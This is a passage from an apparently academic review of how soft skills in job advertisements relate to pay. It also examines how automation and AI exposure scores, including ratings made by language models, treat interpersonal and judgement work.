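For example, 28 of 210 advertisements for Java developers asked for communication skills. Those 28 jobs paid £46,536 on average and the other 182 paid £43,170, a reward of 7.8%. The researchers then averaged each skill's rewards over all job titles, giving more weight to titles with more advertisements. To find out which averages could be due to chance, they shuffled the sets of soft skills among the advertisements a thousand times and recalculated the rewards each time.

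Delegation, team building, leadership and strategic planning were associated with higher salaries. Listening skills, willingness to learn, punctuality, politeness, a friendly personality and staying calm were associated with lower ones. The researchers point out that the skills linked to higher salaries describe people with authority over others, while those linked to lower salaries describe people who take instructions.

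The pay penalties also follow gender stereotypes. The researchers matched their skills to a standard psychological list of traits considered desirable in men or in women. Asking for one of the seven "masculine" traits they could match was associated with 2.6% higher pay on average, and asking for one of the five "feminine" traits with 1.7% lower pay. Empathy and respectfulness, both typical of fields that employ mostly women, carried pay penalties.

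Employers in fields dominated by women ask for different soft skills from employers in fields dominated by men, and for slightly fewer of them. Their advertisements mentioned 3.00 soft skills on average, compared with 3.20 in fields dominated by men. The researchers' discussion is inconsistent about which group of fields asks for more, but the counts are clear.

The American and British findings can both be true because they compare different jobs and different words. Deming and Kahn left out all non-professional jobs, which made up about 40% of their advertisements. The British data include care work, shop work and other jobs where an employer may list many attitudes and few qualifications. Across the whole labour market, the total number of soft skills can therefore fall as pay rises, even if a programmer who has to talk to clients earns more than one who does not, a point on which the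 two studies agree.

The American premium also applies only to cognitive and social skills. A request for someone punctual or polite would count as neither. Deming and Kahn put words such as "organized" and "energetic" in their character category, but they chose not to report how it relates to pay, because they had no theory for interpreting the result. They suggest that listing character skills may be a sign of a lower-paid job that requires obedience, even if such skills are valuable in every job. The British researchers found something similar.

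Seniority probably explains part of the pay premium for leadership. Comparing advertisements with identical job titles separates senior posts from junior ones only if the title states the level. If the advertisement mentions ten years' experience only in the body text, the comparison wrongly attributes the pay for that experience to the soft skill.

The difference between these groups of words matters more for automation than the average. A total of soft-skill mentions combines requests for someone to run a department with requests for someone to arrive on time. Colombo and colleagues' soft skill degree, for instance, counts attitudes and values together with thinking and social interaction, so either kind of job may have a high degree.

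### What employers have asked for since AI arrived

Azamnouri and colleagues found that 88.6% of their 500 advertisements for machine-learning jobs asked for collaboration and 72.2% for communication. The rates in advertisements for ordinary software engineering jobs were statistically indistinguishable from these. Most of the requests for collaboration concerned work across roles, such as between an engineer and a product manager, rather than membership of a team.

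These figures are far above the 33% of programmer advertisements in which Deming and Kahn found a social skill. Part of the gap arises because Azamnouri and colleagues also counted implied requests, which made up about one in five requests for collaboration and one in four for communication. But without these, about 70% of the machine-learning advertisements contained a request for collaboration, more than twice Deming and Kahn's figure. The remaining difference could come from ten years of change, the countries covered or employers' growing habit of including such phrases, and the two studies cannot separate these causes.

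Even prompt engineers, who write instructions for language models, seem to need to communicate with people. Vu and Oppenlaender found only 72 advertisements for prompt engineers, less than 0.5% of those for the five data and AI jobs they examined. In the skill profile of those 72, communication (21.9%) ranked just behind knowledge of AI (22.8%) and ahead of prompt design (18.7%). With so few advertisements, a handful of employers could have changed the order.

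Surveys ask employers directly. The polling company Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works on higher education, questioned 2,500 Americans who make hiring decisions. Marken and Malek Ash (2026), in *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most*, report for Gallup that AI has changed what two-thirds of employers look for in entry-level workers. According to NPR's *Job hunting?* (2026), the employers rated these skills "very important" in new entry-level hires:

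| Skill | Employers who call it "very important" |
|---|---|
| Communication | 83% |
| Civil discourse (disagreeing politely and listening to other views) | 69% |
| Critical thinking | 68% |
| Adapting | 65% |
| Technical or job-specific knowledge | just over half |
| Using AI tools | 30% |

Lin (2026), in *Employers ranked AI tool skills last of 8 in a Gallup survey*, reports that using AI tools came bottom of the eight skills in a survey Gallup carried out in August. Employers in every industry put communication at the top. AI's effect on the skills employers seek varied a lot with the size of the organisation. In organisations with 500 to 999 employees, 83% said AI had affected the skills they look for, compared with 42% in those with fewer than ten.

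A low rating like the 30% for AI skills can mean that the skills are easy to teach, rather than that employers have no use for them. Drexel LeBow's *LeBow Early Career Skills Outlook 2026* (2026), another employer survey, found that new hires typically develop AI skills after they start, and that employers seldom select people mainly for them. Courtney Brown of the Lumina Foundation told NPR that employers want people who can adapt and are not "stuck to one technology". In the Gallup survey, nearly half of employers said that entry-level workers with critical-thinking skills were hard to find, and 38% said the same of workers who can use AI tools effectively.

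Recruiters of business-school graduates also moved communication from third place in 2025 to first in 2026, HR Dive reports. All these surveys share a weakness, which is that employers can rate communication "very important" without having to pay more for it or turn anyone away. A high rating does not protect the job either. Lin describes a survey of more than 600 recruiters in which one in three employers said they were replacing entry-level roles with AI, although communication and other human skills still topped their hiring priorities.

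### House style or real differences in the work

Adding a phrase to an advertisement takes almost no effort, and recruiters often reuse old text. One way to find out how much the phrases mean is to look at what predicts them. For the advertisements whose employers they could identify, Deming and Kahn estimated how much of the variation in whether an advertisement asks for a skill is associated with each of several characteristics.

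| Characteristic | Share of the variation it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Detailed occupation | 2–8% for most skills, nearly 20% for finance and software |
| City, education and experience | roughly 15% |
| Firm | nearly 30% for most skills |
| None of these | about half |

Knowing which firm wrote an advertisement predicts whether it mentions teamwork much better than knowing which job it is for. Studies that give each occupation a single soft-skill score therefore leave out most of the differences between advertisements, although an average over thousands of them can still be precise.

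The firm's share could mean that some firms organise the same job differently, so that their loan officers actually spend more time persuading people. It could also mean that some firms' personnel departments favour the word "teamwork". Deming and Kahn report two signs of house style in their tables, though they do not discuss them as such.

Firms vary widely in how often they ask for social skills, and the jobs they are filling explain little of the variation. A typical firm's share of advertisements asking for social skills differs from the average by about 20 percentage points, and by almost 19 points after adjusting for occupation, industry and city. For specialised software, the same adjustment cuts the difference from 24 points to 14, because much of it comes from some firms hiring more programmers.

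Firms that often ask for social skills also tend to ask for general computer skills, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). The correlation between social skills and customer service is only 0.17. If requests for social skills mainly reflected how much a firm's employees deal with people, we would expect the second correlation to be higher. The pattern looks more like a difference between firms that write long lists of general requirements and firms that write short ones, though office work that needs a bit of everything could also produce it.

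Azamnouri and colleagues found a similar pattern in the machine-learning advertisements, where most requests for communication were generic. Fewer than half of the advertisements that required communication named anyone the candidate would have to communicate with. When an advertisement asks for "excellent communication skills" without naming an audience, applicants have nothing specific to prepare for, and researchers learn little about the tasks in the job.

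The main reason to trust the wording is that it predicts pay. Deming and Kahn's wage data come from a government survey that is independent of the advertisements. Pay is higher where words like "teamwork" and "analytical" are more common, even within the same occupation and after adjusting for city. There would be no reason to expect this if employers used the words at random. Any random use would also weaken the measured relationship, so the true link between these skills and pay could be stronger than the estimates suggest.

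However, a firm's house style may be related to what it pays, since large and successful firms may pay more and also employ specialists who write fuller advertisements. Deming and Kahn found that listed firms asked for social skills in 50% of their advertisements, compared with 42% among all the firms they could identify. They accept that unobserved features of firms or cities could explain their results.

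The Italian results help a little here. If jobs asking for both skills paid more only because generous firms wrote longer lists, the extra pay should appear in the part of pay that depends on the firm. Grasso and Tatsiramos found it in the part that depends on the worker, which suggests that the jobs went to people who could earn more anywhere. But their advertisements did not name the employers, so they could only compare averages for groups of jobs and could not check whether the firms that wrote longer lists also paid well.

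A second reply is that the phrases agree with O*NET. Deming and Kahn checked that each cognitive or social phrase was more common in occupations that scored higher on O*NET-based indices of cognitive or social work. This is reassuring about differences between occupations, although some agreement was inevitable because they had used O*NET to check their keywords. But occupation accounts for only 2–8% of the variation. O*NET has a single profile for loan officers, so it cannot show whether they do more teamwork at a bank that asks for it than at one that does not.

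The wording of job advertisements seems to be informative, but only slightly so for any single advertisement. Requests for cognitive and social skills account for about 5% of the differences in pay between firms. That is enough to learn something from the average of many advertisements, but far too little to treat one mention of teamwork as proof that the job depends on it.

### Requirements that go without saying

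An employer may also leave out a skill because everyone knows the job needs it. For example, nearly all loan officers said in O*NET's survey that they talk to people every day, yet only 42% of the advertisements for the job contain a social keyword. The low figures for nurses and lawyers probably have the same cause.

Employers sometimes state obvious requirements. About 59% of the professional advertisements state an education requirement, and Deming and Kahn note that most advertisements on the main job site for economists ask for a doctorate, which applicants could have guessed. A degree is easy to check, so employers can use it to reject applicants quickly, whereas stating that a nurse must be able to listen would not help them narrow down the applications.

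Deming and Kahn compare advertisements within an occupation to account for skills that employers leave unstated. For example, advertisements for salespeople may rarely mention social skills because every employer assumes them. If some do mention them, the wording may indicate a slightly different kind of sales job. Omissions common to all sales jobs don't affect this comparison.

Studies of automation cannot use this remedy if they compare whole occupations. On the American figures, such a study would treat programming as more social than nursing. If employers are most likely to leave a skill out of an advertisement when it is most essential, occupations that depend heavily on people will get soft-skill scores that are too low. This could hide a real relationship between soft skills and safety from automation or create a false one, depending on which occupations are affected.

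In the Gallup survey, 83% of employers called communication very important, while Deming and Kahn found a social keyword of any kind in only 36% of advertisements. The comparison is rough, because the years and jobs differ and keyword searches miss some requests. Still, many employers who want a good communicator evidently do not say so in their advertisements.

### Vacancies that never appear online

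Online advertisements are an uneven sample of jobs. Burning Glass, which supplied the American data, aims to collect nearly every vacancy posted online, but it misses jobs that employers fill by word of mouth or with a notice in the window. Its coverage is most representative for professional jobs, which is one reason Deming and Kahn left out other jobs. Their findings therefore do not describe cleaners, drivers or shop assistants, although much of the worry about automation concerns such jobs.

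The data are also incomplete. In the professional data, 37% of advertisements don't name the firm, usually because a recruiter posted them and wanted to keep the client's name private. All the findings about firms come from the remaining advertisements. Grasso and Tatsiramos could use only about 70% of their Italian advertisements, because the rest lacked a province, a sector or an occupation. Their pay records also exclude agriculture and the public sector, including state schools and public hospitals, where many jobs involve working with people.

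Researchers can check the coverage of job advertisements against official figures. Grasso and Tatsiramos calculated vacancy rates for each sector from their advertisements and compared them with those of the Italian statistics office. The two were reasonably close in level and movement over time. This makes it less likely that whole sectors are badly under-represented, but it cannot show whether advertised jobs within a sector resemble unadvertised ones.

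Advertisements also describe the workers employers want to hire, while wage and employment figures cover current workers. Occupations where people often quit produce many advertisements for each job. If a researcher pools all advertisements, a call centre that replaces half its staff every year will count for more than an office of the same size where nobody leaves.

### Advertisements drafted by a language model

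Most of the evidence that wording predicts pay predates the common use of language models. The advertisements Deming and Kahn studied end in 2015, and the Italian ones end in 2019. For both sets, a person at least had to choose the phrases or copy them from an earlier advertisement.

A manager can now give a language model a job title and ask for a complete advertisement. Because the model has learned from many existing advertisements, it will tend to include the soft skills that usually accompany that title. If the manager posts the draft unchanged, "strong communication skills" reflects what other employers have written and reveals little about this job. Adding five more soft skills takes the manager no extra effort. Many professionals already relied on language models at work by April 2025, when Vu and Oppenlaender collected their LinkedIn advertisements, so some of those advertisements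 may have been written this way.

If employers used software to draft job advertisements, researchers could look for its effects. Advertisements for the same occupation would become more alike, so occupation would account for more than the 2–8% that Deming and Kahn found, and the firm would account for less. The link between soft-skill phrases and pay within an occupation would weaken. Unless researchers rule out these changes, a rise in soft-skill mentions in recent advertisements could come from the software rather than from a change in what employers want.

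## How automation scores treat interpersonal and judgement work

Researchers who compare the soft skills in job advertisements with the risk of automation need a score for how easily machines could do each occupation's work. For jobs that consist largely of persuading, advising or deciding, the score depends a good deal on the method. Some researchers assumed that machines cannot do interpersonal work. Others asked people or language models to judge each task, or counted what people already use AI for.

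### Expert labels and three bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne's probabilities of computerisation, which Colombo and colleagues used, began with a workshop of machine-learning researchers in Oxford. The participants labelled each of 70 occupations 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks and 0 if not. They labelled only occupations they felt sure about.

Frey and Osborne then picked nine O*NET ratings to represent three "bottlenecks", the kinds of work they expected to hold up automation:

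- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and working in cramped or awkward positions.
- Creative intelligence: originality and fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Finally, they trained a statistical classifier on the labelled occupations. It estimated how the chance of being labelled 1 changes with the nine ratings, and gave each of 702 occupations a probability. Roughly, an occupation gets a high probability if most of the labelled occupations with similar ratings are labelled 1.

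The belief that interpersonal work resists automation entered this score at two points. Frey and Osborne chose O*NET ratings that they expected to reflect obstacles to automation, and the experts probably had similar obstacles in mind when they labelled occupations. The classifier could still have contradicted this belief by linking persuasion to automation, if the experts had labelled occupations that need a lot of persuasion as automatable. The labels fit the ratings well, which Frey and Osborne treated as a sign that the labels were consistent. But nobody tested whether machines could do the work, so the fit shows only that the experts' opinions agree with O*NET's ratings. The same limitation applies to any study that regresses this score on advertised soft skills.

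An occupation's probability of automation depends on how its nine ratings compare with those of the labelled occupations. Talking is not one of the nine, so an occupation that involves dealing with people all day can still get a high probability. Loan officers, for example, got 0.98.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, matched the probabilities to 681 current occupations. A quarter of these had a probability of 0.07 or less and another quarter had 0.88 or more, so the score rates many occupations as either very unlikely or very likely to be automated. Yet Eloundou and colleagues think AI tools would rarely be able to do nearly all the work of an occupation. Later researchers therefore mostly scored tasks or abilities and averaged the results.

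### Patents and benchmarks

The economist Michael Webb compared the wording of patents with that of O*NET tasks. He extracted verb-object pairs, such as "diagnose disease", and scored a task highly if similar pairs were common in patents. He did this separately for robots, software and AI, and ranked occupations from 1 to 100 on each.

This method has no built-in assumption that soft skills are safe from automation. If few inventors have patented ways of calming customers, that task gets a low score, which is some evidence that it is less exposed. However, inventors and O*NET may describe the same work in different words. A patent on "generating responses" could cover much of what a bank adviser does when "advising clients", and a comparison of verbs and objects would probably miss the overlap.

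Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started from areas where AI had made measurable progress on benchmarks, such as image recognition and translation. They asked online workers how closely each area related to each of O*NET's 52 abilities. This gave every ability an exposure, which they averaged for each occupation:

Occupation's exposure = Σ (ability's exposure × importance × level) ÷ Σ (importance × level)

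Importance and level are O*NET's ratings of how much the occupation depends on the ability and how much of it the work needs.

The 52 O*NET abilities behind the score are cognitive, physical, psychomotor or sensory. O*NET classifies persuasion, negotiation and social perceptiveness as skills, so the score leaves them out. A sales job's score depends largely on abilities such as understanding speech and expressing ideas aloud, which language technology affects directly. When Felten, Raj and Seamans adapted the score to language models in 2023, telemarketers ranked as the most exposed occupation. The score includes no assumption that interpersonal work resists AI, but it also can't measure resistance that comes from trust or tact.

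*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's patent-based score and Felten, Raj and Seamans's score. Both are meant to measure exposure to AI, so researchers may reach different conclusions about soft skills from the same advertisements depending on which score they use.

### Rating tasks by the time a language model saves

The most widely copied method is the one in *GPTs are GPTs*. Eloundou and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without a loss of quality. People and GPT-4 separately applied these labels to the tasks and work activities in O*NET:

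| Label | Meaning | Weight in the main score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model cannot halve the time at equal quality | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone can halve the time | 1 |
| E2 | A language model alone cannot, but software built on top of one could | 0.5 |

An occupation's main score is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2:

Exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

Suppose a bank adviser has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. The adviser's exposure is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. In most of their calculations, Eloundou and colleagues gave double weight to the tasks that O*NET calls "core". The average occupation scored 0.30 using the human labels. That average would be 0.14 if only E1 tasks counted, or 0.46 if E2 tasks counted in full.

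Under the instructions to raters, any task requiring "a high degree of human interaction" is E0. The rule's only example is a demonstration given in person. A literal reading would assume that interpersonal work is safe, but the worked examples further down do not follow one. Negotiating purchases or contracts is E2, on the grounds that each side could write down its view and a language model could resolve the dispute. Prescribing medication is also E2, even though a doctor must still make the final decision. Software that suggests replies for customer service agents to use in live conversations appears as a typical E2 application.

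Raters therefore had to decide for themselves how much interaction was too much. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that both human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where many people would have to change their habits, and decisions and counselling, where rules or customs call for human judgement or empathy. These tasks depend on soft skills, so soft-skill labels are probably the least reliable. The human raters also knew language models better than the jobs. Those hired for the work had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and raters mostly didn't know which occupations an activity came from.

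Eloundou and colleagues then examined which O*NET skills are associated with high exposure. They rescaled each skill's importance so that the lowest value was 0 and the highest was 1, then estimated its association with exposure, holding the other skills constant. The table shows the estimated difference in exposure between occupations at the two ends of the scale, based on the human labels.

| Skill | Counting only E1 | Main score | Counting E2 in full |
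|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.64 | +0.62 | +0.61 |
| Writing | +0.37 | +0.47 | +0.57 |
| Active listening | +0.13 | +0.21 | +0.45 |
| Speaking | −0.03 (not distinguishable from zero) | +0.13 | +0.29 |
| Monitoring one's own or others' performance | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.23 |
| Critical thinking | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.13 |

Occupations that depend on speaking and listening were more exposed on the main score, despite the rule about human interaction, while those that depend on critical thinking were less exposed. Combining communication and critical thinking into a single "soft skills" measure would hide these opposite associations.

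The figure for critical thinking compares occupations that are equal in reading, writing and listening but differ in critical thinking, and few real jobs differ in that way. The raters were judging a model that could take in only about 2,000 words at a time, so critical thinking may look less safe if the exercise is repeated now.

The analysis also leaves out most of the skills at issue. O*NET classes persuasion, negotiation, social perceptiveness, and judgement and decision-making as cross-functional skills. Eloundou and colleagues used only programming from that group, because they already knew that the models could write code. Their results therefore cover talking and listening but provide little evidence about persuasion.

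### Scoring the text of one advertisement

All the scores described so far give each occupation one number. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, instead used two language models in two stages to score 9.4 million American job advertisements individually. The advertisements came from Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass) and ran from January 2021 to June 2025.

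1. A small Llama model read the job title, the description and the skills that Lightcast had found in the text. It listed between three and ten tasks and matched each one to a group of either "specialised" or "common" skills. Common skills are general workplace skills, a category that takes in many soft skills.
2. GPT-5-nano labelled each task E0, E1 or E2, using a rubric adapted from the one in *GPTs are GPTs*.

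Wang and colleagues give tasks matched to specialised skills a weight of 2 and tasks matched to common skills a weight of 1, reasoning that specialised tasks are more central to a job. The advertisement's exposure is again E1 + 0.5 × E2, but E1 and E2 are now shares of the total weight.

One of the two worked examples is an advertisement for a senior technical consultant. It has seven specialised tasks and one common task, so the weights total 15. The tasks labelled E1, mostly building and deploying software, have a combined weight of 11, and the two labelled E2 have a combined weight of 4. The exposure is 11/15 + 0.5 × 4/15, or 0.87.

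The other example is an advertisement for a retail sales associate:

| Task | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Greet customers and help them find goods | 1 | E0 |
| Explain products and answer questions | 1 | E0 |
| Resolve complaints and give after-sales support | 1 | E0 |
| Process sales at the till | 2 | E0 |
| Handle cash, card and digital payments | 2 | E0 |
| Stock shelves and organise displays | 2 | E0 |
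| Monitor stock and report shortages | 2 | E2 |

Wang and colleagues report an exposure of 0.07 for this job, which is the result if all seven tasks count equally (0.5 × 1/7). With the weights they describe, it should be 0.09 (0.5 × 2/11). The job appears to have very little exposure to generative AI under either calculation.

The three customer-facing tasks are all "common", so they count for half as much as taking payments. This weighting reduces the influence of soft skills on the score, whether or not those skills are safe from automation. If GPT-5-nano had labelled explaining products and resolving complaints as E1, which would be reasonable for a shop that also sells online, the job's exposure would rise to 0.27 with the stated weights and to 0.36 with equal weights. Errors in labelling soft-skill tasks therefore distort the score less than they would with equal weights, but real changes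 in what AI can do for customers also affect it less.

Average exposure across the sample was 0.40, though it changed over time as employers changed what they asked for. Advertisements for senior posts averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 for junior posts and 0.38 for the rest. Senior posts usually involve more judgement, so a need for judgement does not seem to keep exposure low on this score. Finance and insurance had the highest industry average at 0.58, while retail averaged 0.29 and hotels and restaurants 0.24. Work in shops and restaurants involves a lot of customer contact but also a lot of lifting and carrying, and the industry averages do not separate the two.

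### Stakeholder work in the British civil service

Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, applied a similar method to 283,484 vacancies in the UK Civil Service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the tasks. Eight language models, including Claude, estimated what fraction of each task's content current AI systems could perform, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

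The method is illustrated with an advertisement for a job leading stakeholder engagement for a team that analyses personnel data. The stakeholders are the managers and other colleagues who use the team's work.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of eight models | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular reporting on personnel issues | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Engaging with stakeholders | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
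| Acting as the contact for customers | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Communicating with senior leaders | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gathering requirements for automated solutions | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Designing and building those solutions | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.07 |

Each task has a quarter less weight than the one before it, on the assumption that employers list the most time-consuming duties first. The post's exposure is the weighted average, 0.44. The three stakeholder tasks have more than half of the total weight, so the post would score about 0.65 if the models rated them as highly as the reporting task.

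The rubric gives a score of 0.0 only to tasks that need physical presence, physical action, "in-person live judgement" or abilities beyond current AI. A score of 0.2 means a person does the substantive work and AI helps with preparation. The instructions again build in the assumption that AI cannot do some interpersonal work. An earlier draft went further and put tasks requiring deep empathy, complex negotiation or high-stakes moral judgement in the lowest band.

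A test of that draft gives some idea of how much such wording matters. Ledingham and colleagues had Claude score 5,623 tasks with the full instructions, then again without the rubric, telling it only that the scale ran from 0 to 1. Without the rubric, 83.5% of the scores stayed within 0.1 of the original, compared with 94.6% when they repeated the full instructions. Claude therefore seems to judge most tasks similarly without the written rules, and removing an assumption from the rubric will not make a score neutral if the model applies that assumption anyway. The researchers did not report the result for interpersonal tasks separately.

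The eight models disagreed most about whether a task needs a human. One vacancy, for example, involved reading aloud to a visually impaired judge. One model scored the task 1.0 because software can turn text into speech, while two scored it 0.0 on the grounds that the job called for a human reader. Both scores are defensible because the models agreed on what the technology can do and differed on what the task is.

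Fifteen civil service specialists in AI tools scored 71 of the tasks, and they too agreed poorly with one another, at 0.36 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their average, however, correlated at 0.89 with the average of the eight models. Averaging evidently removes much of the noise in individual opinions, but it would not remove a belief that most people and most models share, such as that stakeholder work needs a person.

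The choice of model affects the level of exposure more than it affects the ranking of tasks. Average scores in the civil service study ranged from 0.27 for Claude to 0.44 for the models that gave the highest scores, while the models' rankings of tasks correlated at 0.76 on average. Ledingham and colleagues also cite a replication by Yin, Vu and Persico, who gave the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* to three leading models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. A claim such as "a third of this job is exposed" is therefore much less reliable than a claim that one job is more exposed than another.

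Exposure scores also depend on the source of the task list. Ledingham and colleagues found that the average exposure for economists was 0.39 using tasks from civil service advertisements, 0.53 using O*NET's list and 0.61 using ISCO's. Under their method, job titles and grades are weak predictors of exposure. Profession and grade together accounted for only 4% of the variation in task scores, and 65% was between tasks within the same role.

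### Indices that start from human strengths

Some researchers have reversed the procedure by first deciding what makes work hard for machines and then looking for it in each job.

Schaal's index is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines, and the reverse. One explanation is that evolution had a very long time to perfect skills such as grasping and seeing, while mathematics is recent and people vary a great deal in how well they do it. Three language models rated about 19,000 O*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors:

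- Performance variance (PV): how much people differ in their ability at the task. A large difference counts as a sign that machines can do it.
- Tacit knowledge (TK): how much the task relies on intuition and experience that people cannot easily put into words. A lot of it counts as an obstacle.
- Data abundance (DA): how much digital material exists for training an AI system.
- Algorithmic gap (AG): how far the brain is better suited to the task than a neural network is. A large gap counts as an obstacle.

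A task's score is 0.25 × (PV + TK + DA + AG), where a higher value for any factor means the task is easier to automate. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with core tasks counting double.

The index treats tacit knowledge as a human advantage, which should lower the exposure scores of jobs that rely on judgement. Yet management was among the most exposed categories, along with science and technical work, while construction, agriculture and maintenance were the least exposed. Management may need a lot of tacit knowledge, but people also differ widely in how well they manage, and the index counts that variation towards exposure. The tacit knowledge factor was negatively correlated with the other three, so they partly offset it when all four are weighted equally. A researcher who thought tacit knowledge was the main obstacle to automation could give it more weight and find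 managers less exposed.

Schaal intended the index to reflect lasting features of tasks rather than the abilities of current models, but it still correlates at 0.72 with the score from *GPTs are GPTs*. Schaal takes this as a sign that AI ratings of tasks are robust to changes in the instructions. The correlation could also arise because language models' ratings reflect a general association between certain jobs and the threat from AI, which would produce similar answers to differently worded questions.

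Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon built their index, EPOCH, from five groups of soft skills: empathy and emotional intelligence; presence, networking and connectedness; opinion, judgement and ethics; creativity and imagination; and hope, vision and leadership. A task scores highly if it draws on them. Loaiza and Rigobon chose these groups because they think people complement machines in these areas, so the score measures how human-intensive a task is by their definition. If occupations whose advertisements mention empathy and leadership have high EPOCH scores, that confirms that both measures pick up the same skills, but it can't show that machines lack those skills.

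Economists at the International Monetary Fund kept Felten, Raj and Seamans's exposure score and added an index of complementarity, which estimates how likely AI is to support the people in an occupation rather than replace them. They built the index from the training an occupation requires and O*NET's ratings of its working conditions, such as face-to-face discussion, public speaking, responsibility for other people and the seriousness of mistakes. The higher an occupation's complementarity, the more they reduce its exposure score. Judges and surgeons are highly exposed but also high in complementarity, so their scores fall more than those of clerks, who are exposed but low in complementarity.

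Unlike other scores, this adjustment separates whether AI could do the work from whether society would let it. A court, for example, may not accept a machine's verdict however good it is. But the IMF economists assumed that face-to-face contact and responsibility protect workers, and their index includes no data on whether employers keep people in such roles. A loan officer's daily meetings with customers count as protection in the index even if the bank plans to move those meetings to a chatbot.

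### What people use AI for

Records of how people use AI offer an alternative to raters' opinions. For the Anthropic Economic Index, researchers at Anthropic used the company's own model, Claude, to match millions of Claude conversations to O*NET tasks, then counted which tasks and occupations appeared most often. Researchers at Microsoft did something similar with Bing Copilot conversations. They labelled each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI was doing.

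The distinction between the user's goal and Copilot's activity matters for soft skills. If somebody asks Copilot how to dispute a bank charge, the user's goal is to sort out a bill, but Copilot is advising a customer, as the bank's adviser would have done. Users' most common goals were gathering information and writing. Copilot's most common activities included giving information and assistance, teaching and advising. Sales jobs, which involve a lot of explaining, were among those with high scores.

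This result is direct evidence that many people turn to AI for advice and explanation, and it requires no assumptions about interpersonal work beyond the choices made in labelling conversations. It doesn't show that the advice was as good as an adviser's, or that anyone would have paid an adviser for it. Low use is also ambiguous. If few people ask a chatbot to chair a meeting, the reason may be that it would do it badly or that nobody has set one up to try.

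Agreement between usage data and exposure ratings varies widely across comparisons. Schaal reports correlations above 0.7 between the Microsoft data and the score from *GPTs are GPTs*. Ledingham and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each civil service task resembled any of 680 O*NET tasks that people commonly use Claude for. This similarity had a correlation with their own exposure scores of only 0.28 for tasks and 0.39 for whole vacancies. These correlations are probably low partly because similar wording is a crude guide to similar work.

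### Older automation and AI scored side by side

Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, used GPT-4o to score 19,200 O*NET tasks in 862 occupations for both older automation and AI. The two questions were whether industrial robots and machines could perform the task without human intervention, and whether general AI models such as GPT-4o could do it. For each question, roughly a third of the tasks received a yes.

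Fan also condensed about 200 O*NET ratings into three indices of an occupation's cognitive, manual and interpersonal demands. He used principal component analysis, which replaces many overlapping ratings with a few combinations that keep as much of the variation as possible. The older kind of automation was concentrated in occupations with high manual demands, while AI mainly affected occupations with high cognitive demands.

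The same rater scored the same list of tasks for both kinds of automation, so differences between raters or task lists cannot explain this contrast, whereas they could explain a gap between Frey and Osborne's score and a newer one. The questions explain some of the contrast. An industrial robot cannot write a report or reassure a customer, so office work was always likely to score low for older automation. The AI score is GPT-4o's estimate of what models like itself can do.

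Other scores show a similar contrast. Eloundou and colleagues found that their exposure score was negatively related to Frey and Osborne's once they held other measures constant, which they attributed to physical tasks that language models cannot do. Schaal's index showed the same negative relationship. Interpersonal jobs tend to involve less manual work, so they could look exposed to AI for that reason alone. A researcher would have to compare jobs with similar manual and cognitive demands to find out whether dealing with people itself adds to exposure.

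## Studies that join advertised skills to automation scores

Few researchers have compared the soft skills in job advertisements with an automation score. The best-known attempt is the Italian study by Colombo and colleagues, which appeared as a working paper in 2018 and in *Information Economics and Policy* in 2019. Its results are mixed, although readers often take them to show that soft skills protect jobs. Some of them follow from how Frey and Osborne built their automation score.

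### Which Italian occupations ask for soft skills

Soft skills make up 40% to 59% of skill mentions in each of five broad occupational groups. The table's last three columns show how soft-skill mentions divide among the three largest kinds.

| Occupational group | Soft skill degree | Thinking | Social interaction | Attitudes and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business, computing, engineering, science | 44% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
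| Teaching, law, arts, health professions, social services | 59% | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Care support, security, catering, cleaning, personal services | 56% | 16% | 31% | 33% |
| Sales, office work, farming, construction, repair | 44% | 16% | 24% | 36% |
| Production and transport | 40% | 15% | 18% | 36% |

Advertisements for cleaners and care assistants have almost as high a soft skill degree as those for teachers and doctors. Advertisements for managers and engineers have the same degree as those for sales and office staff, but thinking skills make up a larger part of it for managers and engineers.

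### Comparing whole occupations

Colombo and colleagues ran regressions across 892 occupations to see which advertised skills were associated with a higher or lower probability of computerisation, as scored by Frey and Osborne. They controlled for the education and experience employers asked for, and for each occupation's mix of regions and industries.

The overall soft skill degree had no detectable relationship with the probability of automation. An occupation whose soft skill degree was ten percentage points higher had a probability 0.2 points higher, well within the margin of error. Education had a much stronger relationship, with the probability about six points lower where ten more advertisements in every hundred asked for a university-level qualification.

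The results changed when they split soft and digital skills into kinds. For each kind, the next table shows the difference in automation probability associated with a share of an occupation's skill mentions that is ten percentage points higher, when the combined share of languages and non-digital hard skills is lower by the same amount.

| Kind of skill | Difference in automation probability |
|---|---|
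| Thinking | −8.2 points |
| Social interaction | −3.2 points |
| Application of knowledge | −0.9 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Attitudes and values | −0.8 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Business and administrative software | +9.7 points |

Colombo and colleagues explain the last row by pointing to clerks, bank tellers and credit analysts, whose jobs require such software and have very high probabilities of automation.

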